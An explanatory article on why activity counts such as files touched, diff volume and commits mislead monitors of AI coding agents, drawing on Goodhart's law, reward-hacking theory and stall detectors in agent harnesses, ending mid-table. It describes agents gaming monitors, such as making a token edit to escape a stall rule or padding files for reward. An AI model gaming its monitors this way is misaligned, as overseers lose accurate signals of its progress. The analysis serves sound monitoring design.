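# How file counts, diff volume and other activity measures mislead the monitoring of AI agents

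## What progress monitors measure, and what progress is

Progress monitoring means watching an AI agent work, or reading the record afterwards, to judge whether it is getting closer to finishing its task. An agent here is a language model run in a loop, in which it calls a tool, reads the result and acts again. The harness is the software that runs the loop and supplies the model's tools and context. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results. The monitor is the person or program that watches a run and decides whether to continue it, redirect it, stop it or send it for review. Many monitors are programs of only a few lines.

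Most monitors rely on quantities that a program can easily count, such as the number of files an agent has changed. These counts are proxies, measured in place of the quantity that matters. Most of the evidence about them concerns coding agents, because coding agents produce the most things that can be counted.

### A short run

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, includes the code for a small practice environment. The environment contains one file with a faulty function, add(a, b), which returns a − b, and a test that checks whether add(2, 3) equals 5. The agent can view the file, edit it, run the tests or submit, and it has twenty steps.

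A capable agent needs about two actions. It views the file, notices the minus sign and sends back a version with a plus sign. The harness runs the test itself after every action and ends the run when the test passes. A check that does not rely on the agent's own report is called a verifier.

The diff is the list of lines that differ between the old and new versions of the file. Here the agent deleted one line and added one, so the diff volume (lines added plus lines deleted) is 2 and the number of files touched is 1. The edit action in this environment replaces the whole file, so for the same repair in a 500-line file, the agent would have to write 500 lines to produce a diff volume of 2. In a real project, the agent would then make a commit, which stores the new state of the code in the project's history.

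Roitman also gives the general loop in pseudocode. After each step, the loop stops with success if the verifier passes, and hands over to a human if the budget has run out or the last three steps show no progress. It runs for at most fifty steps. A test determines whether the verifier passes, and subtraction gives the remaining budget. To detect a lack of progress, the pseudocode calls a function named "no_progress_detected" but doesn't define it, so a monitor's designer has to choose something measurable for it to check.

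### The signals

The usual candidates are these:

- Files touched: the number of distinct files the agent has created, edited or deleted.
- Diff volume, and with it churn, the repeated rewriting of the same code, including changes the agent later undoes.
- Commits, and pull requests, which propose a set of commits for inclusion in the main code.
- Steps, one per tool call or per turn of the model, depending on the harness.
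- Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that its provider bills for.
- Log growth: whether the run's output file is still getting longer.
- Repeated errors, or repeated actions of any kind.
- Tests passed, as a number or a share of the whole suite.
- The agent's own statement that it has finished or is getting somewhere.

Ordinary tools supply activity counts. Anthropic's July 2025 documentation for the coding agent Claude Code lists lines of code modified, commits, pull requests, tokens and cost among the metrics it exports. The current documentation explains how an organisation can build team dashboards and alerts from such data. Some automated monitors use little else. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost-control system for coding agents, gives a judging model a digest of the number of turns, edit churn, distinct files edited, error outputs, test runs and repeated identical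 failures, along with the last 24 actions. The digest omits file contents and the text of the task. The designers evidently distrust the file count, since they tell the judging model that a run far past the typical length with recurring failures is a likely dead end, "even if it touches many files".

Definitions of repetition differ. The stuck detector in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, flags a run when the same action ends in an error three times or more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an action as repetitive when the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, regardless of the result. It found such repetition in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. Under this definition, an agent that checks three times in a row whether a long build has finished is being repetitive.

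The number of tests passed is a better measure of progress than any activity count, but only to the extent that the tests capture the intended result. The agent's own report of progress is the easiest signal to obtain, and a loop can keep running on it for a long time. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a deployed loop that accepted all 57 of its evaluated cycles while outside measures such as sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

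### The usual no-progress rules

Roitman calls no-progress detection the most important safety mechanism after the cap on steps, and lists four common rules for it. When a rule fires, the loop saves its state and hands control to a human or a supervising program.

1. Output hash comparison. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. If the last three outputs or file states have the same fingerprint, the loop is cycling.
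2. Error repetition. The same error message appears in *k* consecutive iterations.
3. Metric plateau. A number such as the test pass rate has not improved by a set margin in *k* steps.
4. Diff entropy. The size of the code changes per iteration is falling toward zero, which Roitman interprets as "progressively smaller, inconsequential edits".

Each of these can flag a run that is going well. An agent that spends three steps reading changes no files, so a fingerprint of the files cannot distinguish reading from idling. An error message can stay the same while the agent rules out one possible cause after another. The pass rate can stay flat until the agent makes the fix, and Roitman concedes elsewhere in the chapter that a single pass/fail result for a thousand-test suite doesn't show whether a change has brought the code closer to a repair.

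The diff rule is the oddest of the four. It concerns size, so "entropy" is a loose name for it. Diffs also shrink when a run is converging, as a large first draft is followed by corrections and then perhaps a one-character change that makes the last test pass. An agent that completely rewrites the same module in every iteration never triggers the rule. In Roitman's own practice environment, the entire task is a two-line diff.

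His sample harness also has a rule in code that hashes each tool call with its arguments and stops the run when the same hash appears too often in a recent window. An agent that alternates between editing and running the tests issues an identical test command each time. Because the hash leaves out the results, enough of this normal behaviour will end the run.

A false stall is an alarm on a run that is progressing. False progress is the opposite error, a signal of progress from a run that is making none. Roitman acknowledges the tension between them when he writes that the function has to avoid both premature termination and infinite cycling.

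### Four uses of a signal

How much a false stall or false progress costs depends on what the monitor does with the signal.

The mildest use of a progress monitor is to raise an alarm. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a harness with a detector that fires when the model repeats a failing command, gets the same error several times or rereads the same material without making an edit. For a repeated failure, the harness points out the repetition and tells the model to try a different action, and the model continues. A false alarm uses some tokens and may change the agent's direction needlessly, for example when it had good reason to read the file again. If the alarm goes to a person, it takes up their attention, and people who get many false alarms tend to stop answering them.

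Errors matter more when the monitor decides whether to stop a run. A false stall ends a run that might have succeeded and loses whatever the agent had worked out, unless the harness saves the state. False progress lets the run use up the rest of its budget, though the cap limits that loss. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for agents that revise an answer over several rounds, and it measures how much the answer changed separately from how good the answer is. That seems right, because an answer that has stopped changing may be finished or stuck.

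A third use is to compare agents, where the errors do not average out over many runs. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, examined 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed reliably on at least two of six workflow measures, such as the number of actions, test runs or file writes. The counts also depend on settings. The same model in the same harness took 31.3 actions per run at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at the highest. Ranking agents by activity could therefore mostly rank their working styles. The system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) makes similar comparisons within a single search. It saves snapshots of an agent's machine, ranks them on simple signals such as file edits and test activity, and starts new attempts from a promising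 one, so a poor ranking means the next attempt starts from a poor state.

Finally, developers can use a signal to reward or train the agent. *Process rewards* score the intermediate steps of a run, and *AgentPRM* (2025) bases the score on the expected chance of future success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards give denser feedback than a reward for the final outcome but are harder to collect and easier to hack. An error in a reward changes the agent itself. If developers reward lines written, training produces an agent that writes more lines in every later run, including those that nobody monitors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once someone optimises for it.

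### Progress as a change in the chance of success

All of this assumes that there is something for a signal to be wrong about. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent will correctly finish the task within its budget, given the state of the run at time t. Progress over the interval from t to u is then

V(u) − V(t).

The state includes the code, the contents of the agent's context and the remaining budget. Reading can be progress because it changes the context. Idle steps can be negative progress because they use up budget. "Correctly" means the result does what the task requires and leaves the rest of the program working. A passing test suite is evidence of this, but sometimes weak evidence.

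The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied models that solve mathematics problems step by step, and defined the progress of a step as how much it changes the likelihood of a correct final answer. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure to agents in text simulations of household chores and school science. A run earns 1 if the agent completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success within that limit. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also explain why volume misleads. Opening a cabinet may print a long list of objects unrelated to the goal and leave V unchanged, while heating a mug prints a brief confirmation and may satisfy the last unmet condition of the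 task.

The change in V is more useful for choosing between steps, while V itself is more useful for deciding whether to stop a run. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks by V alone keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. When deciding whether to stop, however, a run that stays at 0.95 should continue even though it has made no recent progress. A run whose V has tripled from 0.01 to 0.03 may still not be worth the money.

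V(t) already averages over everything this agent is likely to do next, so the expected change in V over the next step is zero. Progress in this sense therefore measures whether a run is going better or worse than usual for that agent, and routine work that the agent almost never gets wrong hardly changes V. Similarly, Setlur and colleagues found that a very capable solver can succeed from almost any point, so nearly every step scores close to zero when measured with that solver. V depends on both the agent and the state, so putting a stronger model into the same half-finished repository raises V without any edits.

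### Why nobody can read V directly

V depends on all the ways a run could continue from a given point, and a live run shows only one of them. The closest thing to a measurement is to restart the run many times from that point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this by restoring the exact environment, giving the agent its recorded messages with nothing added, and letting it continue on the remaining budget with fresh randomness. It estimates V as the fraction of continuations that succeed. To certify that a run has passed the point of no return, the method uses up to 24 continuations and requires a 95% upper confidence bound on V below 0.15. By the standard (Wilson) formula, 24 failures out of 24 give a bound of about 0.10, and a single success raises it to about 0.17, which is too high to certify.

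Progress is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two such estimates. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replays a coding run from successive points and subtracts the averages. With 20 independent replays at each of two points and V near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16, so a real gain of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from noise even after 40 extra runs. The paper holds the randomness of the environment fixed across replays to make small numbers of replays usable. Even so, the method is suited to research after the fact, because a live monitor could not reasonably run 40 replays to judge one run.

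A method that needs less computation is to train a second model, a critic, to estimate V from the agent's situation. Gao and colleagues tested their critic on 195 pairs of possible next actions with different estimated success rates. It ordered 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each success rate was estimated from only three continuations, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in those estimates. The critic did much better when the difference was large. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of them correctly. Despite its weak overall accuracy, using the critic's value of the resulting state to choose among four candidate actions still raised the agent's success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% under a majority vote.

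Estimates made in hindsight are easier to get than estimates made during a run, but they measure something different. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, has a model assign a probability of success to each step of a run that has already failed. The instructions require the model to lower the probability at the critical mistake and end below 0.2. This may locate the mistake, but a monitor cannot use the outcome while the run is still going.

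Roitman proposes keeping a running estimate of the probability of success during live use, updating it with the verifier's score at each step, and calling a human when it drops below a threshold. He would set the threshold at 0.9 for a medical agent and at 0.5 for one that summarises content, because wrongly carrying on does much more harm in the medical case. This is V with a cut-off, and its accuracy is limited by that of the verifier's scores.

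### Four intervals of one run

To see how counts can differ from progress, suppose an agent has to find out why a billing program leaves the last day of the month out of its reports. The project has 60 tests, one of which fails because it reproduces the fault. V starts at 0.30.

The agent first reads for twelve steps and finds the cause, a date comparison that stops one day early. It then fixes the faulty line, a two-line diff, and all 60 tests pass. It goes on to restructure the reporting code across nine files instead of submitting the fix. This breaks the program's ability to export reports as PDF, which no test covers. Last, it deletes 400 lines of code that no part of the program uses. Those lines included an outdated copy of the export routine that kept turning up in the agent's searches, so the agent is now slightly more likely to notice what it broke.

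| Interval | Steps | Files touched | Diff volume | Tests passing afterwards | V before and after | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that finds the cause | 12 | 0 | 0 | 59 of 60 | 0.30 → 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Two-line fix | 2 | 1 | 2 | 60 of 60 | 0.60 → 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 900-line rewrite | 25 | 9 | 900 | 60 of 60 | 0.85 → 0.35 | −0.50 |
| Deletion of dead code | 3 | 2 | 400 | 60 of 60 | 0.35 → 0.40 | +0.05 |

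Ranked from most to least progress, the intervals come out as follows.

| Ranked by | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in V | Reading | Fix | Deletion | Rewrite |
| Files touched | Rewrite | Deletion | Fix | Reading |
| Diff volume | Rewrite | Deletion | Fix | Reading |
| Steps | Rewrite | Reading | Deletion | Fix |
| Gain in tests passed | Fix | Other three tie | | |

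Ranking the work by files touched or diff volume exactly reverses the true order. The reversal is exact because of the numbers chosen for the example, which shows that a count can rank work backwards but not how often real counts do. Counting steps gives the reading some credit but ranks the fix last. The gain in tests passed correctly identifies the fix but makes the rewrite look harmless, because no test covers the PDF export.

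Roitman's rules do no better on this run. A fingerprint of the files would indicate a stall after the third step of reading, nine steps before the agent finds the cause. The diff-size rule would not fire as the agent moves from a two-line fix to a 900-line rewrite, because the diffs are getting larger. By the end, the agent has changed 1,302 lines and V has risen by 0.10. If a monitor had ended the run right after the two-line fix, the gain would have been 0.55.

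## Why a useful proxy stops tracking progress

Counting edits is a reasonable way to begin, because an agent can't repair a program without changing it, and some failed runs contain no edits. Problems start when someone uses this relationship to judge or steer runs. Economists and social scientists described the problem in the 1970s, and later work distinguished several mechanisms that need different remedies.

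### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. As he recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?*, the Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, and it preferred a broad measure of money, £M3, for judging monetary conditions. After the Bank lifted the limits in 1971, banks competed for deposits by raising the interest they paid, arguably to the point where some customers could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Such a loan raises the measured quantity of money without financing any spending. The relationship for £M3 broke down within a couple of years, while the one for a narrower measure, M1, held. Goodhart noticed similar breakdowns in most developed countries,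 and the worst was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart jokingly proposed "Goodhart's law", under which "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that such regularities can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data. A relationship between diff volume and success can likewise be real but depend on the particular models, harnesses and tasks it came from.

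The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (1997, p. 308, as cited in *Measure, manage, manipulate*). Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, is about audit in British universities, and her version covers any measure that people aim at. Goodhart's version is about a statistical relationship that someone uses for control. It fits monitoring more closely because a monitor can control runs without giving the agent a target.

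The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974. He wrote that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will also tend to damage the work itself, or "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". When Soviet planners judged factories by the weight of their output, nail factories made the largest nails, and when planners counted items, the factories made the smallest. When managers at an employment office counted cases handled, staff gave quick, ineffective interviews. Similarly, rewarding an agent for lines of code would favour a few enormous changes, and rewarding it for commits would favour many tiny ones.

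### Four ways the relationship fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types. In its basic setup, a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps the cases where M is at least some threshold *c*. A monitor that stops every run with fewer than *c* changed lines is such a regulator, with the number of changed lines as M.

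**Regressional.** A proxy contains noise, so choosing cases with a high proxy also chooses cases with a lot of noise. Suppose that M is a run's diff volume and G its progress, both measured from the average and scaled so that one unit of progress adds one unit to the diff. Then M = G + N, where N is everything else that makes diffs larger or smaller, such as a wordy coding style or a reformatted file. Let G and N be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. The variance of M is then 5, and

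E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)) = M / 5.

A run whose diff is 5 units above average is therefore expected to have made only 1 unit more progress than average. The other 4 units are, on average, noise. About one run in 80 has a diff at least that large, and 13% of runs with a diff of exactly that size have made less progress than the average run. A monitor that compares two random runs and picks the one with the larger diff will pick the one with more progress about 65% of the time.

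In this model, a larger diff still predicts more progress. But reading a score of 5 as five units of progress overestimates it, and raising the threshold increases the error, because at a score of 10 the expected progress is 2 and the expected noise is 8. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but its size depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 0.25 instead of 4, a run scoring 5 units above average would have an expected progress of 4.

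**Extremal.** The calculation relied on the relationship staying the same however large the diff gets, which it often doesn't. Suppose that a run that touches *f* files makes *f* − 0.05*f*² of progress, in arbitrary units. For one, two and three files this gives 0.95, 1.80 and 2.55, which is close to a straight line, and a developer with records of small changes would reasonably conclude that each further file adds a little under one unit. But progress peaks at ten files, falls to zero at twenty and is negative beyond that. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the straight-line formula is too simple outside the observed range. In their other kind of extremal failure, the process itself changes. For example, diffs of up to a few hundred lines may consist mostly of code the agent wrote, while diffs of ten thousand lines may come mostly from a code generator or a package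 manager. A formula that is correct for the agent's own code would then be useless for the largest diffs.

Both types can appear when a monitor only selects among runs. The causal type appears when the monitor, or the person running it, intervenes.

In a **causal** failure, a metric tracks progress until someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link. Understanding a bug tends to lead an agent both to edit the code and to finish the task, which is why diff volume correlates with success. If the harness interrupts an agent that is still reading and orders it to make an edit, the diff grows but the agent understands the bug no better, so the old correlation doesn't apply to that edit. Commit counts can fail in a slightly different way. If an agent commits each time it completes a piece of work, the count tracks completed pieces. If a developer then makes the harness commit every five minutes,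 the count measures elapsed time instead. Neither failure requires noise or a mistaken formula.

**Adversarial.** Here another party with different, though not necessarily malicious, aims changes what the proxy means. Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "cobra effect" for cases in which the regulator supplies the incentive, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An agent that earns reward for each file it touches could split one module into twelve, or add a comment to every file in the project. Such behavior had little effect on files per change in the original records, so nobody had allowed for it. The other party may also act without any incentive from the regulator. If buyers rank coding agents by merged pull requests, a vendor can demonstrate its product on tasks that break into many small pull requests.

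The four types often occur together, but they need different remedies. A better estimate can correct for regressional noise, and data from larger changes can reveal an extremal failure. Neither helps much once the monitor's own instructions or another party's response has changed how diffs are produced.

### Effort moves to the measured task

Economics has a standard model of Campbell's point about damage to the work. An employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. If the worker's time is limited, paying for the measured task means the worker gives up pay for every hour spent on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, use a model of this kind to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Rewarding a measure can therefore be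 harmful even when it is accurate for its own task.

For a coding agent, the measured task is editing and the neglected one is usually verifying, which includes running tests, reading callers of a changed function and trying the program. Suppose an agent has 20 steps. If it spends *e* of them editing and the rest verifying, it finishes correctly with probability 0.008 × *e* × (20 − *e*). An even split gives the best chance, 80%. Now suppose training gives the agent a reward of 1 for a correct finish plus a bonus for every editing step.

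| Bonus per editing step | Editing steps that earn most | Verifying steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.08 | 15 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.16 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Success still earns the agent a reward in every row of this example, but editing earns it more. At the larger bonus, the agent never finishes anything, yet its diff volume is twice what it was at the start if each editing step changes about the same number of lines.

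The distortion depends on the trade-off between the tasks. If the harness runs the tests after each edit, as in Roitman's loop, the agent can't save steps by skipping the tests, and a reward for editing does less harm. The reward can still lead the agent to read less, because no harness can do the reading for it.

### Hackable proxies

Computer scientists have asked when any proxy at all is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with policies, meaning rules that give an agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

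J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, one policy scores higher on the proxy while the other scores higher on the true reward. One such pair is enough. In the billing example, going on to the 900-line rewrite produces a larger diff, but stopping after the two-line fix is more likely to succeed.

A proxy can be imperfect without being hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, although it scores some unequal sets the same. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

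The robot has only eight possible policies, but the main theorem concerns sets of policies that include all small variations around some policy, such as taking an action 31% of the time instead of 30%. Unless the true reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable on such a set only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains among policies that already score well on the proxy, since small variations around them are still available.

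Training adjusts a language model's action probabilities by small amounts, which is the situation the theorem describes, so no workable count, including tests passed, is safe under every possible course of optimisation. Hackability alone is therefore no reason to prefer counting tests passed to counting lines changed. The theorem doesn't give the rate or size of the damage. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Their results are for environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The number of distinct files touched fits that form only if the state includes a list of the files already touched.

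The theory is more favorable when a proxy only has to compare a few fixed agents. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has an imperfect proxy that is neither constant nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of that theorem, which fails if the policies differ only along a single line. Two rewards that both change steadily along a line must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders, unless one of the rewards is constant. With the correction, a safe proxy exists for ranking five agents that don't all lie on one line, but the proof doesn't show that diff volume is such a proxy.

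The definition also includes behaviour that has a low proxy score but high true value. Skalse and colleagues consider this less worrying than the reverse when behaviour is complex, because an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to discover it. For a monitor that stops runs, it is the more worrying case, because an agent that reads for a long time and then makes a small, correct fix scores low on the proxy despite doing valuable work.

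A less strict definition is closer to the decisions that developers face. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a base policy, the behaviour against which the designer judges the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J(π\*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true expected reward, π\* maximises the proxy and π_ref is the base policy. For a coding agent, the base policy could be the way it works before anyone rewards edits. The number of edits, if it correlates with finished tasks under that policy, is then hackable if an agent that maximises it would finish fewer tasks than the agent the developer already has.

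### Misleading and gaming

A measure misleads when it gives the wrong impression of progress. An agent games a measure when it raises the number without making the improvement the number is supposed to indicate. Gaming always makes a measure misleading, but a measure can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text on software measurement, retells a well-known case from the early 1980s, when Apple judged programmers by lines of code per day. Bill Atkinson, who wrote a graphics library there, handed in a timesheet showing −2000 lines because he had replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster algorithm. He wasn't gaming the measure, but it gave his improvement a negative score.

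One way to tell an inaccurate file count from a gamed one is to ask whether the agent would have behaved the same way if nobody had used the count. If so, a developer can use past runs with verified outcomes to measure the count's error and correct for it. If using the count has changed the agent's behaviour, those runs reflect its earlier behaviour, so the correction may no longer hold. A model that has learned from its rewards to scatter small edits across a project is gaming the file count, even if it has no intent to do so and no concept of a file count.

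Tracking several measures is a common defence, and Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but for coding agents the benefit depends on which measures are chosen. A large rewrite raises the number of files, lines, tokens and steps together, so tracking all four gives little more protection than tracking one. Combining a count with a verifier works better, because padding the code doesn't usually make a failing test pass.

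### How pressure reaches an agent

*Defining Productivity* states that Goodhart's law applies as soon as people know that someone is measuring them. With AI agents, a measure can stop tracking progress for several reasons, and the agent's knowledge of the measure is only one of them.

Telling the agent about a proxy is the most direct way to stop the proxy from tracking progress. A system prompt might include a warning that the harness will stop any run with no file changes in its first ten steps. A capable model can then avoid being stopped by making a small edit at step nine, and carry on reading. A scratch file with notes does almost no harm, but a hasty change to the code may mislead the agent later in the same run.

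An agent can also receive the measure as feedback, without any explanation of the rule. If the harness reports that no files have changed in the last five steps, the agent's next action is likely to be an edit, because the message implies that it should have made one. In both cases, the pressure ends with the run unless the agent saves what it learned to a memory that later runs read.

Training a model, for example with a reward for lines written, changes its behavior in every later run. The model does not have to represent the measure, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever actions preceded high rewards. Researchers have applied several of these pressures to agents in controlled experiments.

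Developers can also optimise an agent for the proxy, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer who wants more activity on a dashboard tries twenty versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the largest average diff. The model's weights haven't changed and no prompt mentions diffs, but the agent that customers use has been selected for diff volume. The regression calculation applies here too. If the twenty prompts vary in true quality with variance 1 and in noise with variance 4, the winner is expected to be about 4.2 units above average on the proxy but only about 0.8 above average in true quality. Developers can also change the rule itself. *Goodhart’s law* notes that authorities who set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. A team that has promised its managers active agents has little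 reason to look closely at what the activity consists of.

### Selection without awareness

A monitor that stops some runs and lets others continue applies pressure even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer starts 100 runs of the same agent on similar tasks. By chance, 40 begin with a long stretch of reading, and these succeed 80% of the time. The other 60 start editing early and succeed 50% of the time. The developer then adds a rule that stops any run that hasn't produced a diff by a fixed step. The rule stops half of the reading runs because they haven't made an edit by then.

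| Kind of run | Started | Successes without the rule | Stopped by the rule | Successes with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at length | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| Edits early | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 100 | 62 | 20 | 46 |

After the rule is introduced, successes fall from 62 to 46. But the share of runs with a diff by the deadline rises from 80% of all runs to 100% of surviving runs, so a dashboard that reports this share would show an improvement.

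Restarting the stopped runs recovers only part of the loss. Each new run is as likely to be a reader as before, and the rule again stops half of the readers. If the developer keeps restarting until 100 runs have got past the deadline, 25 of them will be readers and 75 early editors. This takes about 125 starts and gives an expected 57.5 successes, still below 62. A stopping rule helps when the runs it stops would have succeeded less often than their replacements, after allowing for the steps already used. In this example, the stopped runs would have succeeded 80% of the time.

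Stopping runs that have no diff by the deadline also hides the evidence against doing so, because nobody sees how those runs would have ended. Without the rule, the developer could have seen that 16 of the 20 runs with no diff by the deadline succeeded, compared with 46 of the 80 that had one. The developer can recover this evidence by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue and recording their outcomes. A handful of runs will give only a rough estimate, but a true success rate of 80% would soon become obvious.

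Selection can also affect training, because developers often train a new version of a model on the old one's successful runs. Readers account for 32 of the 62 successes (52%) without the rule and 16 of 46 (35%) with it. A model trained on the smaller set would probably read less, even though every run in it was correct and no reward was based on diffs. The next set of runs would then contain fewer readers even before the rule was applied.

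### Whether a merely observed count is safe

One could object that this applies only to counts that people act on. If a team just records diff volume and looks at it occasionally, there is no pressure on the measure, and its relationship to progress should hold.

Campbell offers some support for this. In Chicago, people widely trusted the census and were suspicious of the vote counts, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made no use of the census figures. Goodhart's experience also points this way, since M1 held up while £M3, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down. That comparison is imperfect, though, because £M3 included the interest-bearing deposits that banks were newly competing for, so the change in lending rules would have disturbed it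 more than M1 in any case.

The objection holds for gaming and selection, which both require the count to affect something. But a count that affects nothing can still be a poor proxy. The noise in the regression example is present in runs that nobody monitors, and a developer who reads a log a month later will overrate a large diff just as much as a live monitor would. The relationship between lines and success can also shift without any pressure on the count, for example if a new model writes more compactly than the old one or a team moves its agents from bug fixes to large migrations.

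Most teams that collect activity counts soon act on them, even if they never write down a rule for doing so. A manager glances at a chart and cancels a run that shows little activity. A developer choosing between two models with similar test results takes the one that shows more activity.

A count is therefore safe from collapse through use when all of the following are true:

- The agent doesn't see the count, either as an instruction or as feedback.
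- The count has no influence on which runs continue, which results the team keeps or which runs go into training data.
- Nobody chooses models, prompts or harness settings by it.

For the old relationship to hold, the agent, the harness and the kind of task must also be much the same as when someone last compared the count with verified results. Even a count that meets these conditions is only as informative as it was in that comparison. Someone using a proxy like the one in the regression example to choose the better of two runs would choose the wrong one about 35% of the time.

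## Reports from running agent loops

People who run agents in loops sometimes publish accounts of a stall detector or an activity count that misled them, usually as bug reports, code changes or blog posts. These accounts can show that a failure happens and, when the code is public, how it happens, but not how often, because people rarely write about monitors that worked. None of the accounts below gives a false alarm rate.

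### Ralph's circuit breaker

*Ralph for Claude Code* is an open-source program that runs Claude Code repeatedly on the same project until the work is done. It implements a technique that the developer Geoffrey Huntley named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. The program had 8,351 stars on GitHub on 2 April 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to a count of users, so they only roughly indicate how many people depend on the program's rules.

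In each iteration, Ralph loads a file of instructions, runs Claude Code, updates the task list and logs, and checks whether to stop. Claude Code gets 15 minutes per iteration by default. A normal exit requires at least two signs of completion and a status block in which the agent has set the EXIT_SIGNAL field to "true". Ralph finds the signs of completion by matching phrases in the agent's output.

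A separate mechanism, the circuit breaker, handles runs that seem to be going nowhere. In version 0.11.5, the current one in June 2026, it halts the loop when any of these happens:

- Three iterations pass with no file changes.
- Five iterations produce the same error.
- The agent's output shrinks by more than 70%.

Users can change these numbers. The documentation calls the first threshold "no progress" in one place and "no file changes" in another, as if the two were the same. After a halt, Ralph waits 30 minutes by default and then resumes on a trial basis. The halt also resets the session, which erases the agent's conversation history but leaves the project's files unchanged.

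Ralph also exits after three iterations devoted only to testing, which it treats as a sign that the features are complete. An agent that spends three iterations tracking down one test failure could meet that condition too.

### Halted for committing

Some users found that the circuit breaker was halting runs that were going well. *fix(analyzer): detect progress from committed work and embedded RALPH_STATUS* (enlego, 2026) traced the fault to the command Ralph used to look for file changes, `git diff --name-only`, which lists files with uncommitted changes. If an agent finishes a task and commits the result, the list is empty, and Ralph records an iteration without progress. After three completed and committed tasks, the breaker halts the run.

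By the same logic, the opposite error could also occur, though enlego doesn't report it. An uncommitted edit stays in the list until someone commits or removes it, so an agent could change two files once, then do nothing and still appear to be making changes. The table compares two invented runs under a rule that treats any non-empty list as progress.

| Iteration | Agent A | Files listed | Iterations without progress | Agent B | Files listed | Iterations without progress |
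|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes a task and commits it | 0 | 1 | Edits two files, commits nothing | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Finishes a task and commits it | 0 | 2 | Does nothing | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Finishes a task and commits it | 0 | 3, halt | Does nothing | 2 | 0 |

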